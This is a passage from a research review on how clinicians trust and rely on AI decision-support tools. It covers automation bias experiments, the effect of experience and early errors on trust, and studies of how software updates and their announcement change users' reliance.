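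The difficulty of the task matters too. Without alerts, the students in the prescribing experiment missed half of the dangerous prescriptions, which suggests that many could not easily have spotted a wrong alert. Real products may also make errors on cases that people find hard. Readers working alone cleared only 21% of the harmless mammograms that Lunit had marked. Yet Lyell and colleagues found that longer case descriptions and interruptions made no difference to automation bias. Perhaps the students could check a medicine in the drug reference just as easily in a long case as in a short one.

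The size of the planted error also varies. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram grades by one category, so that the wrong grades would look plausible. An error of three categories would be easier to catch.

The experiments also differ in when clinicians saw the AI's advice. The dermatologists and pathologists gave their own answer first, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the suggestion next to the image. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. Experiments that collect the clinician's own answer first may therefore underestimate reliance on products that mark images immediately.

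Planted errors are also far more common than a hospital would tolerate in a product. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases in Dratsch's experiment and in half of the cases in the flawed group of the ChatGPT trial. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so clinicians might over-rely more on a product that seldom fails. But rare errors affect fewer patients. If inexperienced readers were as accurate with correct and incorrect advice as they were in Dratsch's experiment, they would grade about 77% of mammograms correctly with a tool that was wrong 5% of the time and 62% with one that was wrong 30% of the time. Very experienced readers would grade about 80% and 71% correctly.

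Some of the effect these experiments measure may not be specific to automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy under both labels.

### Professional experience

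Experienced clinicians seem to resist wrong suggestions better, although the evidence is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had added false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This is the same gradient as in Dratsch's experiment, but each group had only three readers, so one unusual person could have changed the result.

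*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI advice to health professionals. Ten examined whether expertise affected how clinicians responded to the advice. In five, experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies in the review reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

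In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate) and grouped the experts into four bands of experience. The average score was about 0.5. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, so experts with more than 15 years of experience would score about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. The score covers both good and bad advice, and the researchers warn that experienced pathologists may underuse accurate advice.

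There is also evidence that skilled readers can lose the most. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older computer aid for mammograms. The aid raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless cases, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. An average over all readers would not have shown this difference.

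Experience may help most when the software makes a visible mistake, which would reconcile these results. An experienced reader who sees a mark on a harmless spot can recognise the spot and dismiss it. When the software misses a tumour, she has no specific claim to dispute and must decide on her own to search harder. Taib's readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, handled false marks well but missed many of the unmarked cancers. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser drew attention to this contrast. The explanation remains tentative because no experiment in this section varied both the type of error and the readers' experience.

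According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, Goddard's review found that clinicians rely less on technology as their professional experience and confidence grow, but that familiarity with the technology can reduce their scrutiny and lead them to doubt their own instincts. A senior radiologist who has used the same detection software for six years has both kinds of experience, which may have opposite effects on how much she relies on it.

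### Limits of single-session experiments

Dratsch's experiment comes closest to imitating a release that is worse than the one before. Its readers saw ten correct suggestions and then, without warning, a system that was wrong 30% of the time. In the simple Bayesian model, ten successes raise a new user's estimate of the system's reliability from 50% to 92%. But every reader saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the later errors. Readers who had seen a mistake on the second mammogram might have followed later wrong suggestions just as often. Ten images in one sitting are also a weak substitute for years of work with a product.

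In her editorial, Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI performance might overlook changes after a software update. The eye-tracking study does not test that warning, because its readers had little experience with AI. If the software caused them to miss cancers, long familiarity cannot have been the reason. Regular users might miss even more cancers, or fewer if they have learned which kinds of tumour the product tends not to detect.

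Participants also know that their answers can't harm a patient, which could make them careless, or unusually alert if they suspect a trick. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

Experiments that plant errors in the advice are least informative about the effects of bad experience, because participants usually meet a tool that is new to them. The results cannot show whether years of false alarms would make clinicians reject a better version. To test this, researchers would have to give one group of clinicians experience with a reliable version of a tool and another group experience with an unreliable version, and then show both groups the same advice.

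## Experiments on how earlier results affect later use

In a repeated-use experiment, the same person takes a tool's advice on a series of cases while researchers control how often the advice is wrong or where in the series the errors fall. Participants usually rate their trust as they go, and in many experiments they learn after each case whether the advice was right. Researchers can also give two groups different early experiences and compare how they respond to the same tool. Most of these experiments fit into one sitting, and few involve clinicians. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term performance on a task. Only 57 measured trust, usually with a questionnaire.

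### Nurses and physicians over 21 cases

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot with 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians from an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. Participants then learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost ten points.

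A participant whose trust score was one point higher on one case tended to score about 0.27 points higher on the next, after adjustment for whether the new advice was right and how hard the case seemed. This looks like carry-over from recent experience, but Choudhury and colleagues decline to call it proof of "trust inertia". Some people give consistently higher ratings than others, so two consecutive ratings from the same person will often be similar even if the first has no influence on the second.

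The researchers used two series of cases, both beginning with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones. Trust developed differently in each series.

| | First case | Fourth case (right) | Fifth case (first wrong advice) | Last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, series A | 5.04 | 5.38 | 3.56 | 3.21 |
| Average trust, series B | 4.80 | not reported in the text | 3.54 | 4.32 |

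Participants rated each recommendation before learning whether it was right, so the low score on the fifth case shows that they already doubted the advice. Over the whole sequence, trust declined in series A but not in series B. The reason is unclear because the series differed in their cases and in where the later errors occurred, and only series B had a time limit, of 45 seconds per case. Also, 25 of the 34 participants in series B had more than ten years of experience, compared with 13 of the 34 in series A.

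Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 50%, and rejected 112 of 680 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 16%. The researchers counted cases in which time ran out as rejections. Without those cases, under-reliance falls to 13%.

Learning about the AI's errors did not obviously make participants more careful. They accepted the first wrong recommendation in 28 of 68 cases (41%) and later wrong ones 51% of the time. The later errors may have been harder to spot, and nurses do not usually make primary-care diagnoses, so many may have lacked the knowledge to reject a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Still, the AI was wrong more than half the time, and rejecting all of its advice would have earned more points than accepting all of it.

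### How much one success or failure changes trust

Choudhury and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments by three groups, led by Yang, Kahr and Rittenberg. None of those experiments tested clinicians doing clinical work.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much trust changes after each piece of advice. They showed 75 adults (average age 23) 150 pictures and then tested their memory 40 times. Each time, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received an algorithm's suggestion and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

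| First answer | Algorithm's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as a comparable success raised it. At that rate, a tool has to be right about three times in four to keep trust from falling. The earlier example in which each failure counted three times is therefore realistic, at least for this task. By the end, trust averaged 57 in the group whose algorithm was 70% reliable, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

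The same error also lowered trust more when participants acted on it. Trust fell by 5.0 points on average when they gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion, compared with 3.7 when they kept their right answer. Doctors who catch a tool's mistakes may therefore lose less trust in it than colleagues who act on them. Correct suggestions raised trust more when they corrected a participant's mistake than when they confirmed a right answer. If this holds for clinicians, a specialist who is usually right on her own will gain trust in a good tool more slowly than a trainee will.

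*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (2026) describes a similar experiment with clinicians, in which pharmacists checked filled prescriptions with the help of a pill-recognition tool. When the tool rejected a correct medication, trust fell most if the alert interrupted pharmacists after they had approved the medication. It fell less if the tool's result was on the screen from the start. Two products with the same number of false alarms could therefore cause different levels of distrust, depending on when the alarms appear.

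Changes in trust matter to patients only if they affect what clinicians do. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan (2025) found that laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses under-relied more when their trust was very low and over-relied more when it was very high. But trust and reliance were only weakly linked among the dermatologists Küper studied, so a fall of four or five points on a trust scale might not change any decisions.

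### Early and late errors

An error may reduce reliance more when a person has just started using a tool. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice, with an error either early or late in the sequence. Trust fell after an error at either point and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake. In an earlier experiment with legal cases, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, trust was higher with an accurate model than with an inaccurate one, and it rose with use.

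*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which an early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. The timing no longer mattered when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Clinicians usually have a good deal of control, since they can weigh a risk score against everything else they know about a patient, so timing may affect their reliance less than the main result suggests.

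A rational user should also react more strongly to an early error. In the simple Bayesian model, one failure after two successes lowers the estimate of a tool's reliability from 75% to 60%, while one failure after 50 successes lowers it only from 98% to 96%. But a user who has seen 50 successes and one failure should reach the same final estimate whether the failure came first or last. The persistent drop in *When Algorithms Err* therefore needs another explanation. Perhaps the early error affected how people interpreted later results, or perhaps they stopped paying attention to the algorithm and missed its later successes.

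Not every experiment finds that early errors are worse than late ones. *When the AI is wrong*, a 2025 student conference abstract by Mesters, reports a test of an AI assistant in a simulated chemical plant. Participants rated the assistant as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, and the timing did not affect how much they depended on it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, describes the results of the few existing studies of timing as contrasting and suggests that the effect depends on the stakes, the severity of the error and what users expected.

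Trust can recover very fast when people can see a tool working. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving experiment, trust fell after the automation failed but was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended. Drivers can watch an automated car steer correctly from one moment to the next, but nurses get no such immediate feedback on sepsis alerts and would probably take much longer to regain trust.

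Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes one of the few experiments to last more than one session. Participants planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks while its performance changed. The thesis also draws on interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Across these and her other studies, Kahr found that some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. People tolerated a system's errors better as they became more familiar with it, though she notes that this tolerance is not always appropriate.

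### Tools that get better or worse

Experiments that vary a tool's reliability over time resemble a new release more closely. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked people to identify the dominant colour in 300 images with the help of automated recommendations. For one group, the recommendations improved from 50% correct to 100%, and for the other, they fell from 100% to 50%. Trust declined in both groups, even the one whose recommendations improved. In a second experiment, the tool improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

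Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough. But in their first experiment, the advice was initially right half the time, which is no better than chance when choosing between two colours. A hospital's old release was probably of some use, so the second experiment, in which the advice started at 70% accuracy, may be a better guide to how people respond to an ordinary improvement.

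In a follow-up experiment, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave a similar task to 80 online workers, who answered before seeing the tool's answer. Trust did not change significantly in either group. But when the tool disagreed with them, participants tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse.

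These participants received no feedback, so they may not have noticed the change. As a tool improves, more of its disagreements with the user concern images that the user got wrong, and people are often less sure of their wrong answers. Someone who always switches to the tool's answer when unsure would then switch more often, without having learned anything about the tool. The same could happen with a new release in a hospital, where a rising acceptance rate would look like growing trust.

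Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a version in which 80 online workers learned the right answer after every image. Trust again did not follow the tool's reliability. People who started with the perfect tool reported higher trust throughout. By the last 50 images, their tool was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect, but they still trusted their tool more than the other group trusted its own. Their accuracy also depended more strongly on the tool's reliability, which suggests that they followed its advice more closely.

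This is the clearest sign in these experiments that good early experience can keep people relying on a tool after it gets worse, but the evidence is not strong. Participants first rated their trust after they had begun using the tool, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Judging by the published statistics, the analysis also seems to have treated repeated measurements from the same person as independent, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. Holland and Neyedli also inferred reliance from accuracy instead of counting how often participants followed the advice.

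### A new AI tool and a familiar test

Clinicians may also doubt a tool they have never used. At the end of 2025, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, compared how 372 Danish primary care physicians responded to the urine dipstick, a common rapid test they already knew, and to a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. The physicians read six fictional cases of suspected urinary tract infection. In each case, they estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then answered again after seeing a positive or negative result from the dipstick or the AI tool.

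The researchers told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. The two results were therefore equally informative, but physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 41% less after an AI result. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians largely ignored the tool, changing their estimates by less than three percentage points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% of the dipstick group.

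A negative result should have changed the physicians' minds more than a positive one, because at the stated accuracy a negative result cuts the odds of infection to a third, while a positive result doubles them. The table takes a patient whose chance of infection was 50% before the test and applies Huang and colleagues' estimates of how the physicians responded.

| Result | Correct probability of infection | Typical estimate after dipstick | Typical estimate after AI |
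|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians came close to the correct answer with the dipstick, whether the result was positive or negative, but with the AI they mainly gave too little weight to negative results. As a result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative result from the AI than after one from the dipstick.

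Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Medical schools teach doctors that a negative dipstick result is good evidence against infection, but the physicians had no such rule for the AI. Even those who used the AI treated its positive and negative results as equally informative. Familiarity with a tool therefore includes knowing which of its results deserve more weight. An update that changes the alert threshold could make that knowledge outdated.

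When explaining their choice, physicians who ignored the tool more often mentioned scepticism about AI or a lack of transparency, while those who used it more often mentioned that it drew on more data than they had. Users tended to work in clinics with more video and email consultations. They did not differ noticeably from non-users in age, gender or the quality of their antibiotic prescribing.

The experiment cannot show how bad experience with a product affects later use, because the AI tool was hypothetical. It also compared the dipstick, a chemical test that physicians know well, with an AI tool that was new to them, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of unfamiliarity. To do that, researchers would need to add a chemical test that physicians have never used, or an AI tool that they have used for years. In a hospital's records, a doctor who distrusts AI in general could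 look the same as one who had poor results with an earlier version. An accurate new release might regain the second doctor's trust, while the first might want to know how the software reaches its conclusions.

### Abandoning a tool or continuing to follow it

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They called this tendency algorithm aversion. The sharp falls in trust that Yang measured and the lasting effect of early errors in *When Algorithms Err* fit this pattern.

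Other experiments, however, suggest that people can keep following bad advice despite evidence against it. Choudhury's participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite learning about each error. The doctors in Vinas's experiments kept following a useless classification while their patients' outcomes contradicted it.

People can keep making a tool's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute reported three experiments in which participants completed a simulated medical classification task with or without help from a biased AI. Those who had used the AI made the same errors after the researchers withdrew it. These participants seem to have learned the AI's mistakes as facts about the task.

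Clinicians may therefore keep making some of a faulty release's errors after it is withdrawn. If they have learned a wrong rule from the old version, they might reject correct advice from the new one because it contradicts that rule. Good experience with an old product would then lead to under-reliance on its replacement, rather than the over-reliance people usually expect. Experienced clinicians may be less vulnerable than Vicente and Matute's participants, because they can compare the software's advice with their other training and cases. The risk is probably greatest for trainees who learn a task with the software from the beginning.

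These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish knowing that a tool makes errors from knowing which of its outputs are wrong. Knowing that a tool makes errors is enough for someone to stop using it, particularly if she can do the task without it, as algorithm aversion studies often allow. To reject a particular piece of wrong advice, she also has to recognize that it is wrong. Choudhury's participants knew that the AI was often wrong, but they could not tell from this whether its next diagnosis would be.

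People are more likely to stop using a tool when its errors are obvious, come early or lead to a bad result, and when they are confident in their own judgment. They are more likely to keep following it when its errors look plausible, when they rarely learn the outcome or when they have no good alternative. A cardiologist, for example, might stop using a program that misreads ECGs she can easily read herself, yet accept the same company's wrong advice about a rare skin disease.

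## Experiments on software updates

Most of the experiments described so far changed a tool's reliability without presenting the change as a new version. Other researchers replaced the model partway through the experiment and studied what users noticed, believed and did. The participants were lay people, mostly online workers, and their tasks were not medical. They sorted imaginary boxes, judged mushrooms and gave commands to a car. Two studies also retrained models on data from real patients, but no clinicians used those models.

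### How a better release can lead to worse decisions

Suppose a clinician uses a tool on 100 cases and the old release is right in 80 of them. She has learned which kinds of case these are, so she accepts its advice on them without checking. She decides the other 20 herself and gets 15 right, so 95 of the 100 decisions are correct. The new release is right in 70 of the original 80 cases and 18 of the other 20, or 88 in total. Its backward compatibility, the share of the old release's right answers that it keeps, is 70/80, or 87.5%.

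If she keeps her habits, she accepts the software's 10 new errors. She doesn't benefit from its 18 new right answers on the other cases, because she still decides those alone. Her number of correct decisions falls from 95 to 85, although the software is right in eight more cases.

| What the clinician does | Right among the 80 | Right among the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release: accepts the 80, decides the 20 alone | 80 | 15 | 95 |
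| New release: same habits | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| New release: accepts everything | 70 | 18 | 88 |

She would still do worse than before if she accepted every answer from the new release. To benefit from it, she has to learn where it goes wrong. If she accepted its 88 right answers and decided the other 12 cases alone, getting three quarters of them right as before, her total would be 97 out of 100.

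The update harms her because she knew the old release so well. A colleague who accepted every recommendation would improve from 80 to 88, and one who ignored the software would see no change. A doctor who had always decided those 10 cases herself would lose nothing either. Only an update that keeps every answer the old release got right, which Bansal and colleagues call globally compatible, adds no errors for any user.

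The researchers tested the idea with online workers who judged whether box-like objects were defective, helped by an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were set at random, so workers could not get better at judging the objects themselves. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square. For each object, workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that solved the problem correctly but paid nothing.

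After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin, which had been right 80% of the time, with a version that was right 85% of the time. One group got a compatible update, in which Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, where workers already distrusted it. Another group got an incompatible update, which made errors on objects that the old version had got right. The compatible update raised workers' scores, but the incompatible one left them lower than they would have been with the old, less accurate Marvin, because workers had to learn again when Marvin was wrong.

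The payments made new errors expensive. A worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin was wrong would earn $3.20 per 100 objects. Five new errors among the 80 recommendations she accepts would cut that to $2.20. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 4 cents, she would still earn $2.80. An incompatible update therefore does the most damage where one error outweighs several successes, as it often does in medicine.

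### How many answers change

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility in models trained on real data to predict deaths in hospital. They trained each type of model first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, and compared the two versions by AUC, the chance that a model gives a patient who dies a higher risk score than one who survives. With logistic regression, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%, meaning that the second version was wrong in 60% of the cases that the first had got right. With a small neural network, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.84 and compatibility was 76%.

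AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, while compatibility counts yes-or-no answers, so one can improve while the other gets worse. At the reported compatibility of 40%, the second model can give more right answers than the first only if the first was right in fewer than 62.5% of cases. Few manufacturers would release a model trained on 200 patients, so commercial updates probably preserve more of the old answers.

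Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, found much smaller changes. They used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict the weeks when a patient was at high risk of severe high blood sugar. They split the data into six consecutive periods and retrained the model as each new period began. Between 0% and 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk from one retraining to the next.

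A flip is not always bad. When there are only two possible answers, each flip either corrects an error or creates one. If a share *F* of the answers flip and accuracy rises by *g*, then

share of new errors = (*F* − *g*) / 2

In the clinician's example, 28 of the 100 answers flipped and accuracy rose by 8 points, so 18 answers became right and 10 became wrong. In the diabetes study, a 7% flip rate with no change in accuracy would mean that 35 of every 1,000 predictions became right and 35 became wrong.

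Bilionis and colleagues counted a child's predictions as unstable if more than 20% of them flipped. By this measure, 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones had unstable predictions. The difference by income was small by comparison, at 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households.

The model's average AUC was about 0.60 when the researchers never retrained it and about 0.65 when they retrained it on all past data. Even 0.65 is modest, so doctors might never rely on such a model enough for its flips to matter.

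Developers can reduce the number of new errors when they train an update. Bansal and colleagues propose minimizing

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is the same penalty counted only on cases the old model got right, and *λ* is the weight on *D*. At *λ* = 1, a new error counts twice as much as an error the old model also made. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a very high level of compatibility reduced accuracy more.

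### Noticing an unannounced change

Update opacity is most extreme when users do not notice that a tool has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) reports an online experiment in which participants used facial recognition to identify people in historical photographs. The researchers did not tell participants which model they were using or whether it had changed. They expected participants to notice changes, partly because users of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot had discussed apparent changes online.

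In *What Lies Beneath?*, participants found the updates hard to notice, but the updates still affected their behaviour and performance. People who kept diaries while using the software in everyday life developed different theories about what was going on. These findings suggest that a clinician could start working differently after an update without realizing the software had changed.

Explanations can make an update more noticeable, at least to people who understood the old version. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) ran three experiments with online workers. In one, 361 workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, and in the other two, 394 and 412 workers predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. An AI gave its prediction for each case and highlighted the two features that had influenced it most. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update to the model. In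 the next 15 cases, everyone in the same experiment saw the same predictions, but the highlighted features stayed the same for some participants and changed for others.

In both loan experiments, only participants who had correctly answered all three questions about how the old model worked reliably noticed the new explanations. They made up less than a third of the total, even though the researchers had chosen cases that repeated the same three patterns. If clinicians are similar, those who know a release best are the most likely to notice that its successor works differently, and they also have the most to lose if they miss the change.

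Changing the explanations affected participants' stated opinions of the AI more than their use of its advice. In one loan experiment, the old model had highlighted features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, and the new one highlighted features such as credit score. Satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations compared with participants whose explanations stayed the same. The reverse change lowered satisfaction by 0.39 standard deviations. Stated trust moved the same way, but less clearly. None of the experiments found a reliable effect on how often participants' final answers matched the AI's. A survey after an update could therefore show falling trust among clinicians who accept as much advice as before.

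### Announced updates and the belief that newer is better

Manufacturers often want users to believe that a product has learned from its mistakes. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of such a message. In the experiment, 300 online participants judged an AI's names for pictures, half of them with shapes and half with animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, while others were invented shapes or obscure animals, so participants could not tell whether the AI had named them correctly. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

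Before the last ten pictures, participants read an apology, a denial of fault, a promise to do better, a notice that the model had been updated, or nothing. The update notice worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than no message did, and higher than before the errors began. The promise worked no better than no message. One participant explained, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements."

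Under the simple Bayesian model, a participant who saw 8 right answers in the first ten pictures would estimate the AI's reliability at 75%. If she kept all her old counts, 18 right answers out of 30 would bring her estimate to 59% by the end. If the notice persuaded her to discard them, her estimate would return to 75%. Discarding the old counts therefore explains a full recovery but not the extra trust, which suggests that participants took the update itself as evidence of improvement. The wording may also have contributed, because every message acknowledged that participants had lost trust and expressed hope of regaining it.

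However, the AI did improve after the notice. No group read that the model had been updated and then saw it continue to fail, so the experiment cannot show how long the announcement would have kept trust high if the AI had not improved. The effect Pareek and colleagues report is on trust scores, and participants may not have followed more of the AI's advice.

Participants were also more likely to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar picture if it had just named a familiar one correctly. Clinicians might similarly judge a new release by trying it on cases they can easily check, but this works only if the update changed the software's performance on easy and difficult cases alike.

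Wang and Yin found another sign that people expect updates to help. Among participants who had understood the old model, those who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people are used to advertisements in which the newer product is always better. But participants rated both statements on the same agreement scale in the same questionnaire, so the link could reflect some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. The new model was also slightly more accurate, getting 12 of 15 predictions right instead of 10, although nobody told participants this.

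Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can recognize a harmful update. Their 280 online participants trained a computer-controlled player to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the player's moves, and the software then produced a new version of the player. One group only read a notice that the player had been updated. The other three groups read a warning that updates can make performance worse, then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. One of these groups watched the two versions on the grid where they had just corrected the player, another on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

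When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, participants rejected it 72.7% of the time if they had watched the board with the largest difference, but only 42.0% of the time if they had watched the board they had corrected. Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so asking them which one they preferred would not have shown which one helped them.

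Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. The demonstration could also mislead participants. In the group that read only a notice, where every update took effect automatically, the new version was better on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons but better on average in only 65%. So at least 9 of every 35 updates that failed to help overall looked like improvements on that board. If the other groups saw a similar mix, some participants accepted a harmful update because they had watched it do well. A hospital that tries a new release on a few familiar cases could make the same mistake.

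Participants in the notice-only group had no way to refuse a bad update, so their results can't show how people judge a bare announcement. They ended up with a weaker player than participants who saw the most revealing board (an average score of 8.11 compared with 9.77). An individual nurse usually can't refuse an update either, so a side-by-side demonstration would mainly help her learn which outputs to check.

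In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who gave feedback to a system trusted it less than participants who did not, regardless of the change in accuracy they observed. This result does not fit the idea that users assume improvement. Perhaps correcting a system draws attention to its errors. If so, doctors who report mistakes to a manufacturer might trust the next release less than colleagues who never reported any.

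Together, these experiments moderately support the claim that lay people expect an announced update to improve the software. The evidence that this expectation makes them accept more wrong advice is much weaker.

### Trust carried from one version to the next

*How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* (2024) tested carry-over more directly. Its 27 participants gave ten commands to each of three versions of what they believed was a new voice assistant for cars. The researchers announced an upgrade before the second and third versions. Each version responded correctly to 50%, 70% or 90% of commands, and the study covered every possible order, so some of the upgrades made the assistant worse.

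Trust in a version depended partly on how accurate the previous one had seemed. If the previous version had seemed accurate, a perceived improvement or decline affected trust less. This fits the idea that good experience makes users slower to react to a worse release. The weaker effect of improvements may have a simpler explanation, though, because an assistant that already seems nearly perfect has little room to get better.

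The researchers found no effect of the first two versions on trust in the third and suggest that early impressions fade. But they had only one person for each of the 27 sequences, and their analysis also failed to detect any link between trust in the third version and how accurate that version had seemed. Since the analysis missed such an obvious influence, it can't rule out a weaker one from two versions earlier.

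### From lay people to clinicians

The result from the box-sorting game probably carries over to clinicians better than the others, because it follows from simple arithmetic once users have learned which outputs to trust. But the size of the effect in a hospital is hard to predict. Workers saw the outcome each time they accepted Marvin's answer, so they could learn a rule such as "blue and square" exactly. A radiologist has a vaguer idea of where her software fails, so she has less to lose from an incompatible update. She would also take longer to discover the new errors, since confirming that a scan showed cancer can take months.

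Unlike the workers, a radiologist can examine the case herself and may notice a new error on an easy image. But she can't count on this, since Taib's experienced readers missed some unmarked cancers they had found when reading alone.

The findings about announcements are less likely to apply to clinical practice. Pareek's participants had seen only ten pictures from the unreliable version when they read that the model had been updated. A nurse who has spent years dismissing false alarms may remember several upgrades that made no difference, and she knows that the manufacturer has a commercial interest in promoting the new version. Some doctors may be hard to persuade even with accuracy figures. In Huang's experiment, a third of the physicians in the AI group largely ignored the tool although they had read how accurate it was.

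Professional knowledge could also make clinicians react more strongly to changed explanations. Like the participants who judged loans rather than mushrooms, clinicians have firm ideas about which features matter. A cardiologist who sees a new release highlight an irrelevant part of an ECG might stop following its predictions, partly because an error could harm a patient. The online workers, who risked only a 4-cent bonus on each case, kept following predictions whose explanations made little sense to them.

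Researchers could test much of this without waiting for a manufacturer to release an update. They could let radiologists work with one version of a product until they learn which kinds of cases it tends to get right and wrong, then switch all of them to another version and tell only half about the change. By using archived scans with known diagnoses, the researchers could count how many of the second version's new errors each group accepts and how much of its new correct advice each group rejects.

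## Mammography software: from older detection aids to current AI

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for breast screening reached US clinics in 1998, and many clinicians used it for years before AI products began to replace it. Nearly all of CAD's marks were on harmless tissue, and radiologists had to dismiss them. AI products now do the same job much better, so breast radiologists are a natural group in which to study whether bad experience with an old product makes clinicians reject a good new one.

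### How CAD spread in the United States

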